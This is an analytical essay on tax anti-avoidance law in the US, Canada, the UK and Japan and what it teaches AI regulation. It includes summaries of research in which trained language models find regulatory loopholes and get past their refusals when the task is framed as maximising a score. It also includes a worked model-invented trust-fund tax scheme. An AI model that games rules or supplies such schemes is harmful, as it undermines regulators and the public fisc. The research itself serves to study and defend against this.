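A lack of business purpose isn't enough to trigger this rule. Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, bought truck trailers for C$120 million from a company that leased them back through an intermediary and kept using them. The lender borrowed about C$97 million of the price, and prepaid rent covered the loan, so the lender took little risk. It claimed depreciation on the full C$120 million against its other leasing income.

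The government objected that the lender had hardly any money at stake. The judges unanimously ruled for Canada Trustco because Parliament had based the allowance on an asset's "cost". They took this to mean the price paid, and found nothing in the provisions that limited it to the amount at risk. The House of Lords had reached a similar result a year earlier in a case about Barclays Mercantile's pipeline, when the UK had no general anti-avoidance rule.

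### Britain's double reasonableness test

The UK's GAAR, in the Finance Act 2013, is deliberately narrower. It covers arrangements with a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, but only if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge finds a scheme unreasonable, the taxpayer keeps the benefit if a sensible person could see it differently.

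Judges applying the test consider whether the result fits the policy behind the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer is exploiting a shortcoming in the law. HMRC, the tax authority, must consult an independent advisory panel before it cancels a benefit under the GAAR. Three panel members give an opinion on whether the arrangement was reasonable. The opinion doesn't bind HMRC, but a court or tribunal must take it into account.

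The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme for paying directors in gold. A company provided the gold, and the directors sold it for cash. On paper they also took on an obligation to pay an employee trust in the distant future, which was supposed to mean they had received no taxable pay. The panel concluded that this wasn't a reasonable course of action. It was an easy case because the directors had used gold bullion just to get money from their own company.

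### What counts as one transaction

All three countries allow judges to consider several steps together, but someone has to decide which steps belong to the series. Liberty Global wanted the court to judge step 3 alone, because changing a company's legal form looked like one of the basic choices in the House committee report. The majority answered that the American statute defines a "transaction" to include a series, and that the group had completed all four steps within four days. It warned that if courts judged each step alone, advisers would protect any scheme by including an ordinary step.

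However, the courts didn't use the same boundary throughout. They looked at all of Project Soy to decide whether the doctrine was relevant, but at the first three steps to decide which had substance, and they left the sale in place so that its gain was taxable. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) points out that the whole project had a real effect, since it moved the Belgian stake to the British parent. The company argued on appeal that the doctrine must apply to every step or to none, but the majority refused to consider this argument because the company hadn't raised it before the trial judge.

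Canada's statute extends a series of transactions to include any related transaction completed "in contemplation of" the series. *Copthorne* (2011) shows how broadly this can apply. Canadian law lets a company return its shareholders' original investment to them tax-free. When a parent company merges with its subsidiary, the law cancels the investment recorded in the subsidiary's shares so that the same money isn't counted twice. In 1993 a corporate group had a parent sell its subsidiary to another group company, which made the two sister companies. They then merged, preserving about C$67 million of recorded investment that would otherwise have been cancelled.

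The group made no use of that amount until 1995, when it paid money out to its foreign owner after a change in tax law. It argued that nobody had planned this payment at the time of the sale. The Supreme Court held that "in contemplation of" can look backwards as well as forwards, so a later payment belongs to the series if the company makes it because of, or in relation to, the earlier steps. The court unanimously found the arrangement abusive. This broad definition makes delaying the last step less useful, but a company may not know whether a series has ended.

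### Whose purpose matters

Section 7701(o) refers to the taxpayer's purpose, which is awkward to apply when one company claims the benefit and others carry out the steps. Liberty Global's American company said it hadn't directed the Belgian holding company to take part. The trial judge looked at the American company's purpose anyway, because it had coordinated the project and supplied the idea for some of the securities.

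The company also said the steps helped it comply with Belgian company law. But its board hadn't discussed Belgian law when it approved the project, and its lawyers raised the subject at a much later meeting. The dates suggested the company had added this reason afterwards. In Patel's case, too, the court found that his advisers had written the insurer's business plan after he had decided to form the insurer.

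Canada and the UK avoid some of the enquiry into actual motives by asking what purpose one could reasonably attribute to a transaction, whatever its participants say they intended. Canada has also lowered its threshold for tax purpose. Under the 1988 wording, a transaction escaped the GAAR if its primary purpose was something other than tax. For transactions since 1 January 2024, it is enough to meet the purpose test if the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes". More transactions with mixed motives now meet that test, so more cases will depend on whether the transaction was abusive.

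### How courts find a law's purpose

In *Deans Knight* (2023), Canada's Supreme Court had to choose between a precise legal test and its purpose. A struggling drug company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law generally stops a company from using old losses in a new business after someone acquires control of the company. "Control" normally means enough votes to elect most of the directors.

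An investment firm, Matco, arranged to take 79% of the equity but only 35% of the votes, so it never acquired control in the legal sense. Under its contract with the drug company, Matco also chose the new business and could block most other plans. The renamed company, Deans Knight, raised C$100 million from the public, invested it in corporate debt and used the old losses to shelter its income.

Seven of the eight judges ruled against Deans Knight. They found that Parliament wanted to stop unrelated investors from buying companies for their losses, and that Matco's contract gave it the equivalent of control. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented because she thought the majority had replaced the clear voting test that Parliament had deliberately chosen over a vaguer one.

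*Canada Trustco* depended on the meaning of "cost" and *Deans Knight* on the meaning of "control", both ordinary legal terms. The judges kept to the usual meaning of "cost" because they found no wider purpose behind it, but looked beyond the usual meaning of "control" because the history of the loss rules showed a wider purpose. Even experienced judges found this hard to predict. The Tax Court of Canada ruled for Deans Knight in 2019, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021.

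Under the 2024 amendments, a transaction that significantly lacks economic substance tends to indicate abuse, though this doesn't settle the question. A new preamble also clarifies that the GAAR can apply to a strategy whether or not Parliament foresaw it.

A purpose may be harder to find in a large reform that legislators passed quickly. TaxProf Blog argues that searching for what Congress intended by the 2017 provisions is often futile. Project Soy arguably served the purpose of the dividend deduction if that purpose was to let American companies bring foreign earnings home without further tax, but defeated it if the purpose was to exempt only earnings that Congress had deliberately left out of GILTI. The majority could adopt the second description without much argument because the company had never disputed it.

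### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the purpose of a law is unclear. In Canada, the taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and the avoidance purpose, but the government has to prove abuse, and the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt under *Canada Trustco*. HMRC has to prove its whole case under the British GAAR.

Section 7701(o) does not assign the burden of proof, so ordinary procedural rules apply. An American taxpayer usually has to show that the IRS is wrong, but the burden can shift to the agency if it raises an issue only after the case has started. This happened in *Patel*, where the IRS accepted that it had to prove the lack of economic substance. The emails about maximum premiums made this easy to prove. The IRS lost the economic substance penalty for 2013 because its examiner hadn't met the rule requiring a supervisor's approval.

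| Country | Who must prove abuse or lack of substance | Penalty under the general rule | How a taxpayer can reduce or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually the taxpayer | 40% of the unpaid tax | Disclosing the facts on the return lowers it to 20% |
| Canada | The government | 25% of the tax benefit, since June 2024 | Disclosing the transaction to the tax authority removes it |
| United Kingdom | HMRC | 60% of the cancelled tax advantage, since September 2016 | Giving up the advantage before HMRC refers the case to the panel removes it |

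Canada's penalty also exempts a taxpayer who reasonably relied on published guidance or court decisions about an almost identical transaction. American law has no such exception under section 7701(o). A company can disclose everything, follow independent advice in good faith and still owe a 20% penalty if a court later decides that the doctrine was relevant.

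## Is it better to patch each loophole or to add a general standard?

Legislators can amend the rule that left a loophole open, or add a general standard, such as a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), that also covers loopholes nobody has found yet. Tax systems do both. There is a good economic case for writing precise rules for common conduct and leaving unusual conduct to a standard, but little direct evidence of how much general standards reduce avoidance. Researchers have begun testing whether language models can find loopholes, and their results suggest that patching alone will become harder to sustain.

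### When rules are cheaper than standards

The usual starting point is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules usually cost more to write, because officials have to settle the details before anyone acts. Standards usually cost more to use, because companies have to predict a court's decision and the court then has to make it. Drafting happens once, while the cost of use recurs with every decision, so rules tend to be cheaper for common conduct and standards for rare conduct.

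Suppose a detailed rule on hiring software costs $2 million to draft, and each employer spends $100 checking what it requires. A standard requiring employers to use such software "fairly" costs $200,000 to draft, but each employer spends $1,000 on legal advice.

| Employers affected | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.005 million | $0.25 million |
| 2,000 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
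| 10,000 | $3 million | $10.2 million |

If each amendment costs $300,000, legislators could patch the rule 24 times before the rule cost as much as the standard for 10,000 employers. But the table includes only the cost of writing and applying the law, not the harm done between the discovery of a loophole and the amendment that closes it. That gap lasted about a year for the first AI chip rule.

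The cost of finding out what the law requires also affects whether people obey it. An employer that can check a rule for $100 will probably do so, while one facing a $1,000 bill may guess. Kaplow expects people to follow rules more closely than standards when rules cost less to understand in advance.

He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed laws. A simple rule fits many cases badly, but a detailed one may fit them as well as a standard would. When critics compare a one-line rule with a standard that judges apply in detail, some of the difference they find comes from the level of detail.

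### Keeping the rules simple

The number of employers in the example is fixed, but taxpayers can choose their transactions. A transaction that almost nobody would otherwise make becomes common once advisers notice that it saves tax. The legal scholar David Weisbach used this point to argue for anti-abuse standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). If a tax code contains only rules, its drafters have to provide for every odd transaction, because people will use any gap they leave. If the code also has a standard, they can write a simple rule for ordinary transactions and apply the standard to the rest.

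The two loans in *Ramsay* show the difficulty of patching each loophole. Parliament could have amended the capital gains tax to exclude loans when the lender can move interest from one to another. Advisers could then have shifted value between the loans by changing the repayment dates, and Parliament would have needed another clause. Ordinary lenders would also have had to read each new clause.

The US Treasury tried a general standard in the mid-1990s, when it issued an anti-abuse regulation for partnerships. Partnership tax rules are flexible so that partners can divide profits and losses as their business requires. The regulation lets the IRS recast transactions that use this flexibility in ways inconsistent with that purpose.

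General standards also need updating. Loutinsky's *Gladwellian Taxation* describes general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) in tax law as broad, flexible standards that depend on how judges interpret them and that legislatures often have to rewrite. Canada, for example, amended its GAAR in 2024. Still, rewriting one general provision every decade or two is less work than amending hundreds of specific ones.

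Standards have another weakness in industries with only a few large companies. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance costs each company. Under a standard, the regulator can watch what companies do and infer their costs before deciding what to require. This helps when costs are very uncertain and companies can adjust cheaply if they guessed wrong. But a company that is large relative to its market will choose its behavior to influence the requirement. If three companies dominated an industry and all ran cursory safety tests, a regulator might conclude that thorough tests were too expensive to demand. Companies can't influence a rule this way once the regulator has fixed it.

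### Costs that limit avoidance

Most companies don't exploit most loopholes, even in areas of law without a general standard. Victor Fleischer, another legal scholar, gave an influential explanation in his 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage*, which concerns companies that structure their activities to exploit gaps or differences between laws. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists the five kinds of constraint he identified:

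- Legal constraints, such as the economic substance doctrine.
- Transaction costs, such as Ford's cost of fitting and removing seats in its imported vans.
- Professional constraints. A lawyer who values a reputation with judges and tax officials may refuse to sign an opinion supporting a scheme.
- Ethical constraints, where managers think a scheme is wrong even if it is legal.
- Political constraints. An aggressive scheme may provoke the legislature into passing something stricter.

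These constraints affect companies unequally. A large company can spread the cost of legal advice over more revenue, and it may have more influence over the political response.

Language models that find loopholes would mainly reduce the cost of legal research. They would also weaken professional constraints if a company could develop a scheme without asking a reputable lawyer. They would do less to reduce the cost of changing a physical product or giving up a valuable customer. Companies would therefore be least constrained where they can escape a rule cheaply, for instance by slightly changing the weight they give a score in hiring.

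### Whether rules are more certain

The main complaint about general standards is that people can't tell in advance what they forbid. A company considering a merger that makes business sense and also saves tax may not know whether a court will later call it abusive, and the IRS won't rule in advance on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction. This uncertainty may also lead a cautious company to abandon a legitimate plan over a 10% risk of losing in court, while an aggressive one goes ahead with a plan that has a 60% risk because the tax authority may never examine it.

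In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, Raban rejects the idea that bright-line rules are more certain and predictable than vague standards. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan raised a similar doubt in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, a 1991 article on what they called creative compliance, which is close to avoision. Well-advised companies can contest the meaning of even precise words, so what a rule requires may remain unsettled until a court decides.

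Precise wording can make a company's obligations clear without ensuring that a rule achieves its purpose. The 2022 chip rule was specific enough for Nvidia to be confident that the A800 fell outside it, but the US government had much less certainty that the rule would keep comparable computing power out of China.

Vague standards are still hard to predict. The Canadian courts disagreed about Deans Knight for years, and American judges still disagree about when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. The doubts about rules are most persuasive for conduct close to the boundary, where people look for loopholes. Most taxpayers are far from it and can apply a numerical limit without a lawyer.

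Standards also tend to become more like rules as officials publish guidance and courts decide cases. That makes them more predictable, but it gives advisers new wording to work around. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) shifts the focus from changing the law to changing attitudes. If companies regarded creative compliance as disreputable, legislators would have to rely less on either patches or general standards.

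### Evidence on GAARs

There is little good evidence on how much general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) reduce corporate tax avoidance, and no well-established estimate that legislators in other fields could use. One reason is that a GAAR usually applies to every company in a country from the same date, so researchers have no similar companies without the rule to compare them with.

Countries often introduce a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) alongside other reforms. China introduced its GAAR in 2008 in a new corporate tax law that also cut the standard rate from 33% to 25%. The lower rate alone made avoidance less rewarding, since hiding a dollar of income from tax now saved a company 25 cents instead of 33. A fall in avoidance after 2008 could come from the rate cut, the GAAR or better enforcement.

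Researchers also have trouble measuring avoidance. They often compare the tax a company pays with its accounting profit. If a company earns $100 million in a country with a 25% tax rate and pays $18 million, it has paid $7 million less than the standard rate implies. The difference might come from an abusive scheme, or from a research credit that the legislature wanted companies to use.

Government victories in court over Deans Knight and Liberty Global show that general provisions can defeat particular tax schemes, but not how many other companies changed their plans as a result. Court decisions are also a selective record, because tax authorities choose which cases to bring and nobody sees the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

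Official forecasts have been modest. Congressional staff estimated in 2010 that codifying the economic substance doctrine, with its new penalties, would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, which is less than 0.2% of federal corporate income tax revenue over the period. But American courts already had the doctrine, so the forecast covers only the effect of writing it into the statute. A country without one might gain more.

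### Disclosure regimes

Tax authorities also require people to report certain schemes. A duty to report doesn't make a scheme unlawful, but it means the authority learns what people are doing in time to respond.

In the United States, the IRS publishes a list of transactions it considers abusive. A taxpayer who uses a listed transaction, or one that is "substantially similar", must report it, and so must the advisers who helped. The regulations require a broad reading of "substantially similar" in favour of disclosure, so a small redesign doesn't remove the duty to report. A taxpayer who fails to report a listed transaction owes a penalty of 75% of the tax saved, up to $200,000 for a company or $100,000 for an individual. The IRS also gets more time to examine the return.

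The American list covers a scheme only after officials have learned about it, although the regulations also require reports of some transactions with suspicious features, such as confidentiality terms. Adding to the list became slower after a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the IRS must take public comments before it lists a transaction. The agency has since been replacing its quick notices with regulations.

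Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime, known as DOTAS, has required promoters to report new schemes since 2004. It identifies them by hallmarks, such as whether a promoter would want to keep the scheme secret from competitors or HMRC, or could charge a premium fee because of the tax saving. To avoid these hallmarks, a promoter would have to give up the secrecy or the fee, which are much of what makes selling schemes profitable. Using a different section of the tax code wouldn't be enough. HMRC gives each reported scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns.

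DOTAS helped the government find and close loopholes sooner, but it didn't stop people from selling schemes. In 2012 the National Audit Office found that promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and that HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. Since 2014 HMRC has been able to demand the disputed tax from users of disclosed schemes before the courts decide, so users no longer benefit from years of delay.

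Mandatory disclosure helps a tax authority decide when to write a specific rule. The authority can use a general standard against the first few users of a new scheme, then check reports to see whether the scheme is spreading. If thousands of people adopt it, a specific rule becomes worth drafting. Inspectors still have to find promoters who break the law by not reporting.

### Training a model to find loopholes

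All these approaches developed when finding a good loophole took expensive human expertise. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes by itself if its training rewarded it for doing well under a set of rules. They built 72 simulated regulatory environments:

- 32 historical environments use real regulations with known loopholes, such as those on drug patents, insider trading and airline tickets. The researchers removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes.
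- 20 synthetic environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted in invented regulations.
- 20 fictional environments move the synthetic ones to imaginary worlds and keep the same loopholes.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, by reinforcement learning. Each round went as follows:

1. The model read the regulation, a list of patches and the rules for scoring outcomes. It wrote several plans in ordinary language, without any instruction to look for loopholes.
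2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a list that the first model couldn't see. It worked out the consequences under fixed instructions and gave the plan a score.
3. Plans that broke a patch earned nothing. The others earned more if they outscored the rest of the group, with a further bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. The system converted each successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the list for the next round.

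The researchers then compared the model's plans with the real amendments they had removed. On average, the plans exploited 61.25% of the loopholes that those amendments had closed.

Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same number of attempts. For repeated sampling, they asked the untrained model for many plans at once. For repeated prompting, they showed it the growing list of patches. Evolutionary search combined and altered earlier plans. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

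| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

The headline figure of 61.25% applies only to the 32 historical environments. Training did 7.5 percentage points better there than sampling the untrained model many times, but sampling did better than training in the fictional environments. The untrained model's results may matter more to regulators than the effect of training, because anyone who can run the model can ask it for hundreds of plans.

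Four other models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The training also carried over to new rules. The best version trained on historical regulations beat the versions trained directly on the synthetic and fictional sets by more than 15 points, though choosing the best version afterwards exaggerates the gap.

The models' safeguards did little. The models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused when the task was to maximise a score. When asked to review its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

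### What happened as patches accumulated

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments. The model kept finding loopholes as the patches accumulated, with totals ranging from 12 in the environment based on basketball's salary cap to 65 in the one based on airline tickets. Many later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to fit the patches better. The researchers attribute this to patches that blocked the visible way of scoring points but not the underlying mechanism.

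The simulation of drug patent law is an example. Under a 1984 American law, a drug company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay approval of the competitor's product for 30 months. Companies got several delays in a row by listing more patents. The first patch in the simulation allowed only one delay, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. The patches after that restricted tactics that Congress has considered but not banned.

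The model may have learned this history in training, because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training text could have included discussion of all these reforms. The other historical environments have the same problem, since the researchers built them from documented loopholes. The results from the fictional environments suggest that the models can do more than reproduce known cases, though the loopholes planted there also follow familiar patterns.

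The patches did have some effect. The best scores mostly came early, and in four of the five environments none of the model's plans passed in the final round. That could mean the patches had closed the loopholes, or that 30 or 50 patches had made the rules so restrictive that hardly any plan could comply. A real regulator would need to know which, because rules that restrictive would also stop harmless conduct.

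Larger penalties in the scoring rules didn't solve the problem either. Multiplying them by 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

The simulator limits what we can conclude about real regulation from these results. Gemini 3 Flash both scored the plans and judged whether they matched a real amendment. Its judgments agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but those reviewers had initially disagreed with each other on 17% of the pairs. A broad plan can also earn credit for many loopholes at once. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets, written in a paragraph that also recommended booking early and using a browser's incognito mode, matched nine of ten amendments.

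More importantly, nobody in the simulation applied a general standard. A plan succeeded if it complied with the current patches, as it would in a tax court without an economic substance doctrine. The experiment is therefore evidence that patching alone is a weak response to a persistent search for loopholes. It doesn't show that adding a standard would work better. A future version could test this by having a simulated judge reject plans that defeat a rule's purpose.

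### Tests on 36 tax schemes

Finding a plausible loophole is easier than knowing whether it would survive in court. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 American tax schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's list. Public descriptions of the schemes leave out details to keep taxpayers from copying them, so experts spent at least nine hours reconstructing each one.

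The main tests used models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the older Llama 3.3 for comparison. The researchers asked whether each scheme was viable, meaning that a taxpayer had a reasonable legal basis for trying it, or correct under the law. Without an expert's analysis, the three newer models each classified 34 or 35 of the 36 schemes as viable.

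The researchers then replaced one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could no longer work. Any expert would have rejected all of them, but o3 called 12 viable, Gemini 14, Claude 20 and Llama 31. None of the three newer models called a broken scheme correct, but the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until that happened, so this result is little evidence of the models' judgment.

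Suppose an agency used such a model to screen 1,000 candidate schemes, of which 50 were viable. At o3's error rates, it would flag about 49 of the viable schemes and about 317 broken ones, so only 13% of the flagged schemes would be viable. The real proportion might be higher, since the broken schemes in the test differed from working ones by a single step, which may have made them harder to spot.

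Models were also uneven at designing schemes. When the researchers removed one step from a scheme, the best models restored it fully a little more than half the time. The researchers also asked two models from 2024 to design whole schemes, given only the relevant law, the facts and the goal. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its participants, and two bets that offset each other. Suppose one bet loses $1 million and the other gains $1 million. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, so the taxpayer reports a loss of $900,000. Other participants then add money until the taxpayer owns only 10%. The fund closes the winning bet later the same year, and the taxpayer reports a gain of $100,000.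 The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has an $800,000 loss to set against other income.

A general standard might well defeat this scheme, because the two bets cancel out much as the loans in *Ramsay* did. The expert judged whether the scheme worked under the law in the prompt, and no court has considered it. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the error rates are probably out of date.

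Blair-Stanek and colleagues exaggerate the stakes when they write that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. They cite the IRS's estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which includes ordinary evasion such as unreported cash income.

### Who gains from automated loophole-finding

Regulators could use the same tools before a law takes effect. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype for this purpose. They translated selected laws into a formal language and had software try thousands of ways for a multinational company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. Every complete plan earned the same revenue before tax, so large differences in profit after tax pointed to loopholes. The most profitable plans relied on two provisions of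 Dutch tax law, which correspond to the well-known Dutch sandwich scheme.

The prototype shows which provisions the best plans used, which helps someone drafting an amendment. However, the scheme it found was one its designers already knew about, in a small model containing laws they had selected, and it couldn't find loopholes in laws that nobody had translated.

Governments also have the advantage of deciding when to publish a law, so they could spend months testing drafts with the best available models. They can require companies to get a licence or report what they are doing, which makes it harder for workarounds to go unnoticed. A government could reserve the strongest models for its own use for a time, though that would be hard to sustain if other countries offered similar ones.

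Companies have the advantage once a law is public. They can study its final wording with newer models than the drafters had, and they know their own technology and plans better than any official. A company needs only one gap, so the legislature has to close every important one. Companies can also adopt new software faster than most agencies, and amending a statute may take longer than redesigning a product several times.

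Cheaper legal analysis would also lead more people to look for loopholes. Some rules work tolerably well mainly because finding a way around them costs more than complying. A small business that cannot afford a tax lawyer at $1,000 an hour might pay a few dollars for a model's advice. Some of that advice would be wrong, and the business would owe the penalty, but the tax agency would still have to examine the returns.

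None of the three experiments tested a regulator against a company, so which side has the advantage is a matter of judgment. Governments probably have it before a rule is enacted, if they use the tools, and companies probably have it afterwards, especially where a legislature only patches loopholes. Liu and colleagues recommend testing proposed rules with trained models and having human experts check the results, because the loopholes a model reports may not be real.

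A general standard removes some of the companies' advantage because it can reach a workaround that nobody foresaw. It would be harder to apply if models produced thousands of slightly different workarounds, because a judge would have to study the facts of each one. In the earlier example, a standard was cheaper for 50 employers but far more expensive for 10,000. Automated loophole-finding could make rare conduct common within months, and an agency would then need the power to issue specific rules about as quickly.

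## Which lessons from tax law hold for AI, and which do not?

Tax law's practice of judging an arrangement as a whole applies well to AI, and some AI rules already use it. Its tests of purpose apply less well, because engineers nearly always have a good reason for a design besides avoiding a law. The biggest difference is in the remedy, since a tax authority can cancel a tax benefit years later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

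### A ban that is "80% avoided"

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez compares an AGI ban with tax law. She writes that multinationals legally do "maybe 80%" of what tax law tries to prevent, and that the world can't accept an AGI ban that is "80% avoided". The figure is a guess, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because a government still collects revenue from a partly avoided tax, while a ban on catastrophic systems fails completely if one company builds one.

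Suppose ten companies could build such a system and each has a 90% chance of obeying the ban. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%, even though 90% compliance would be a good result for a tax authority.

Some avoidance is tolerable under most AI laws. If an employer uses a scorecard to escape a bias audit, a court can later order the audit and compensation for applicants, though some will have missed a job they wanted. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it. But if a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download and keep a copy, and a later ruling that the law covered the model won't retrieve those copies. Waiting for a court is therefore reasonable for hiring software but risky for a downloadable model that could help someone make a weapon.

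### Japan's tax authority

A lawyer working in Tokyo, with experience "adjacent to" Japan's National Tax Agency, replied to Hernandez that some tax authorities tolerate much less avoidance. The lawyer described the agency as readier than Western authorities to punish companies that push the limits of the law. According to the lawyer, the agency keeps those limits ambiguous and decides for itself when violating the spirit of the law counts as breaking it, regardless of the text. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't protect anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer thought an AI authority could work the same way.

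Hernandez asked whether this meant a subjective decision each time, and worried that companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. The commenter answered that officials weigh all the circumstances of each case, and that any treaty would need the power to catch companies that move abroad.

Japanese law gives the agency much less freedom than this. The constitution allows new taxes only by law. *A General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR) and the Rule of Law in Japan* (Nagato, 2017) counts Japan among the few countries without a statutory GAAR. Kobayashi (2026) writes in *相続税法における財産評価上の租税公平主義と実質的な租税負担の公平に関する一考察*, an article on valuing inherited property, that officials need a specific provision before they can disallow tax avoidance. He presents this as a personal opinion, but he teaches at the college that trains the agency's staff.

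Thomas's *Japan* describes a case in which the agency lost on this principle. Japan's gift tax didn't apply to foreign assets if the recipient lived abroad. The son of the family behind Takefuji, a consumer lender, moved to Hong Kong in 1997 and kept count of his days in Japan. His parents gave him shares in a Dutch company in 1999, and he moved back a year later. The agency demanded about ¥116 billion, partly because he had meant to avoid the tax. In 2011 the Supreme Court cancelled the demand. It held that his motive didn't change the fact that he had lived in Hong Kong, and that closing any gap in the law was up to legislators.

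The commenter's account of published guidance has more support. The Supreme Court of Japan's *相続税更正処分等取消請求事件* (2022) concerned a man who had borrowed more than ¥1 billion and bought two properties for ¥1.39 billion about three years before he died at 94. The agency's own valuation circular valued them at ¥334 million, so his heirs owed no inheritance tax after deducting the loans. The agency instead used an appraisal of ¥1.27 billion and demanded ¥240 million.

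The court held that the circular doesn't bind the public, but that the agency must treat similar taxpayers alike and needs a reasonable ground to depart from the circular. The large gap between the two valuations wasn't enough, but the court found a reasonable ground because the family had planned the purchases partly to save tax, which was unfair to people who hadn't done so or couldn't. The decision still rested on a statute, which taxes inherited property at its market value. Kobayashi reports that in similar disputes since then, the agency lost one appeal in 2024 and won another in 2025.

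Everyday practice may be closer to the commenter's description than the law is. Chambers' *Tax Controversy 2026* (2026), a guide written by practising lawyers, says that few disputes reach a formal appeal. Companies usually settle them during the audit and have often negotiated an amount. Taxpayers who go to court win less often than in most other countries. A company that expects to deal with the same officials again has reason not to provoke them. An AI authority might develop a similar relationship with a few large developers, but it would have less influence over a foreign company or a start-up planning a single release.

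### Judging the arrangement as a whole

Japan does have anti-abuse provisions for particular fields, such as company reorganisations. The agency used one in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2016. Yahoo Japan wanted to use ¥54.3 billion of another company's tax losses by merging with it. It could qualify if at least one senior officer of each company was expected to stay on after the merger. Yahoo Japan's president became a vice-president of the other company three months before the merger, and all its other directors left afterwards.

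The appointment was genuine, but the court considered its role in the whole plan and ruled for the agency. Nagato explains that the judges asked whether the steps were unnatural, whether they had a reasonable purpose apart from tax, and whether the merger rules were used in a way that departed from their aims.

An AI regulator can also consider several steps together, such as when a call centre transcribes speech and then searches the text for anger. The EU's compute count and the American rule on remote access to chips already combine work that a company has split up.

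This approach works best when one company controls the steps or several companies plan them together, as in most tax schemes. In AI, people who have never met may each take one of the steps. One developer publishes a model, another retrains it, and a customer connects it to other software. Together they may produce a capability that a law restricts, although none of them planned it. The regulator would then have to decide whose conduct to judge.

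### Reasons and effects

The US economic substance doctrine tests both the purpose and the effect of a transaction. A purpose test for AI would miss many of the most important redesigns.

A genuine reason other than saving tax can protect a taxpayer. In April 2022, Japan's Supreme Court allowed Universal Music's Japanese company to deduct interest on a loan from within its group. The court accepted that saving tax was probably one purpose of the arrangement, according to Deloitte's *Supreme Court rules in favor of taxpayer in “debt push down” case*. But it allowed the deductions because the arrangement also helped the group bring its Japanese companies together and run them more flexibly. An AI developer could usually offer an equally good reason.

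| Redesign | Reason apart from the law | Would a purpose test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia slows the A800's links to other chips | None that helps the buyer | Yes |
| An employer cuts a hiring score's weight from 40% to 33% | Little, since most rankings stay the same | Probably |
| A bank replaces a neural network with logistic regression | It is cheaper and easier to explain | Probably not |
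| A developer distils a large model into a small one | The small model is cheaper to run | No |
| A developer uses only some of a model's parameters for each token | Training and use both cost less | No |

A test of effect would catch more of these redesigns, because the regulator would ask whether the redesign changed the danger the law is meant to address. A distilled model that can do nearly everything its teacher model can is nearly as dangerous, however good the reason for making it. But the regulator would have to measure both models' capabilities to compare them. In practice, the test is therefore a function-based definition, and it leads to the same disputes about which evaluations to use and how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities.

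### What would have happened otherwise

To cancel a tax benefit, a court has to work out what the taxpayer would otherwise have owed. The alternative is often obvious. Liberty Global, for example, could have sold its Belgian stake and paid tax on the gain. But some Australian taxpayers argued that without their scheme they would have done nothing and owed no tax. Nagato reports that Australia changed its law in 2013 to defeat this "do nothing" defence.

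AI developers could make the same argument more convincingly, because no standard model size exists for comparison. The developer that trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens might otherwise have used 12 trillion, built a smaller model or dropped the project. A regulator is in a better position if the company sold an earlier version, as Nvidia did with the A100, or if internal documents describe a larger plan that the company cut back.

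Once a tax authority knows what the taxpayer would have owed, it can charge the difference. An AI regulator would instead have to decide whether the company should have tested or reported a model that may already be in use.
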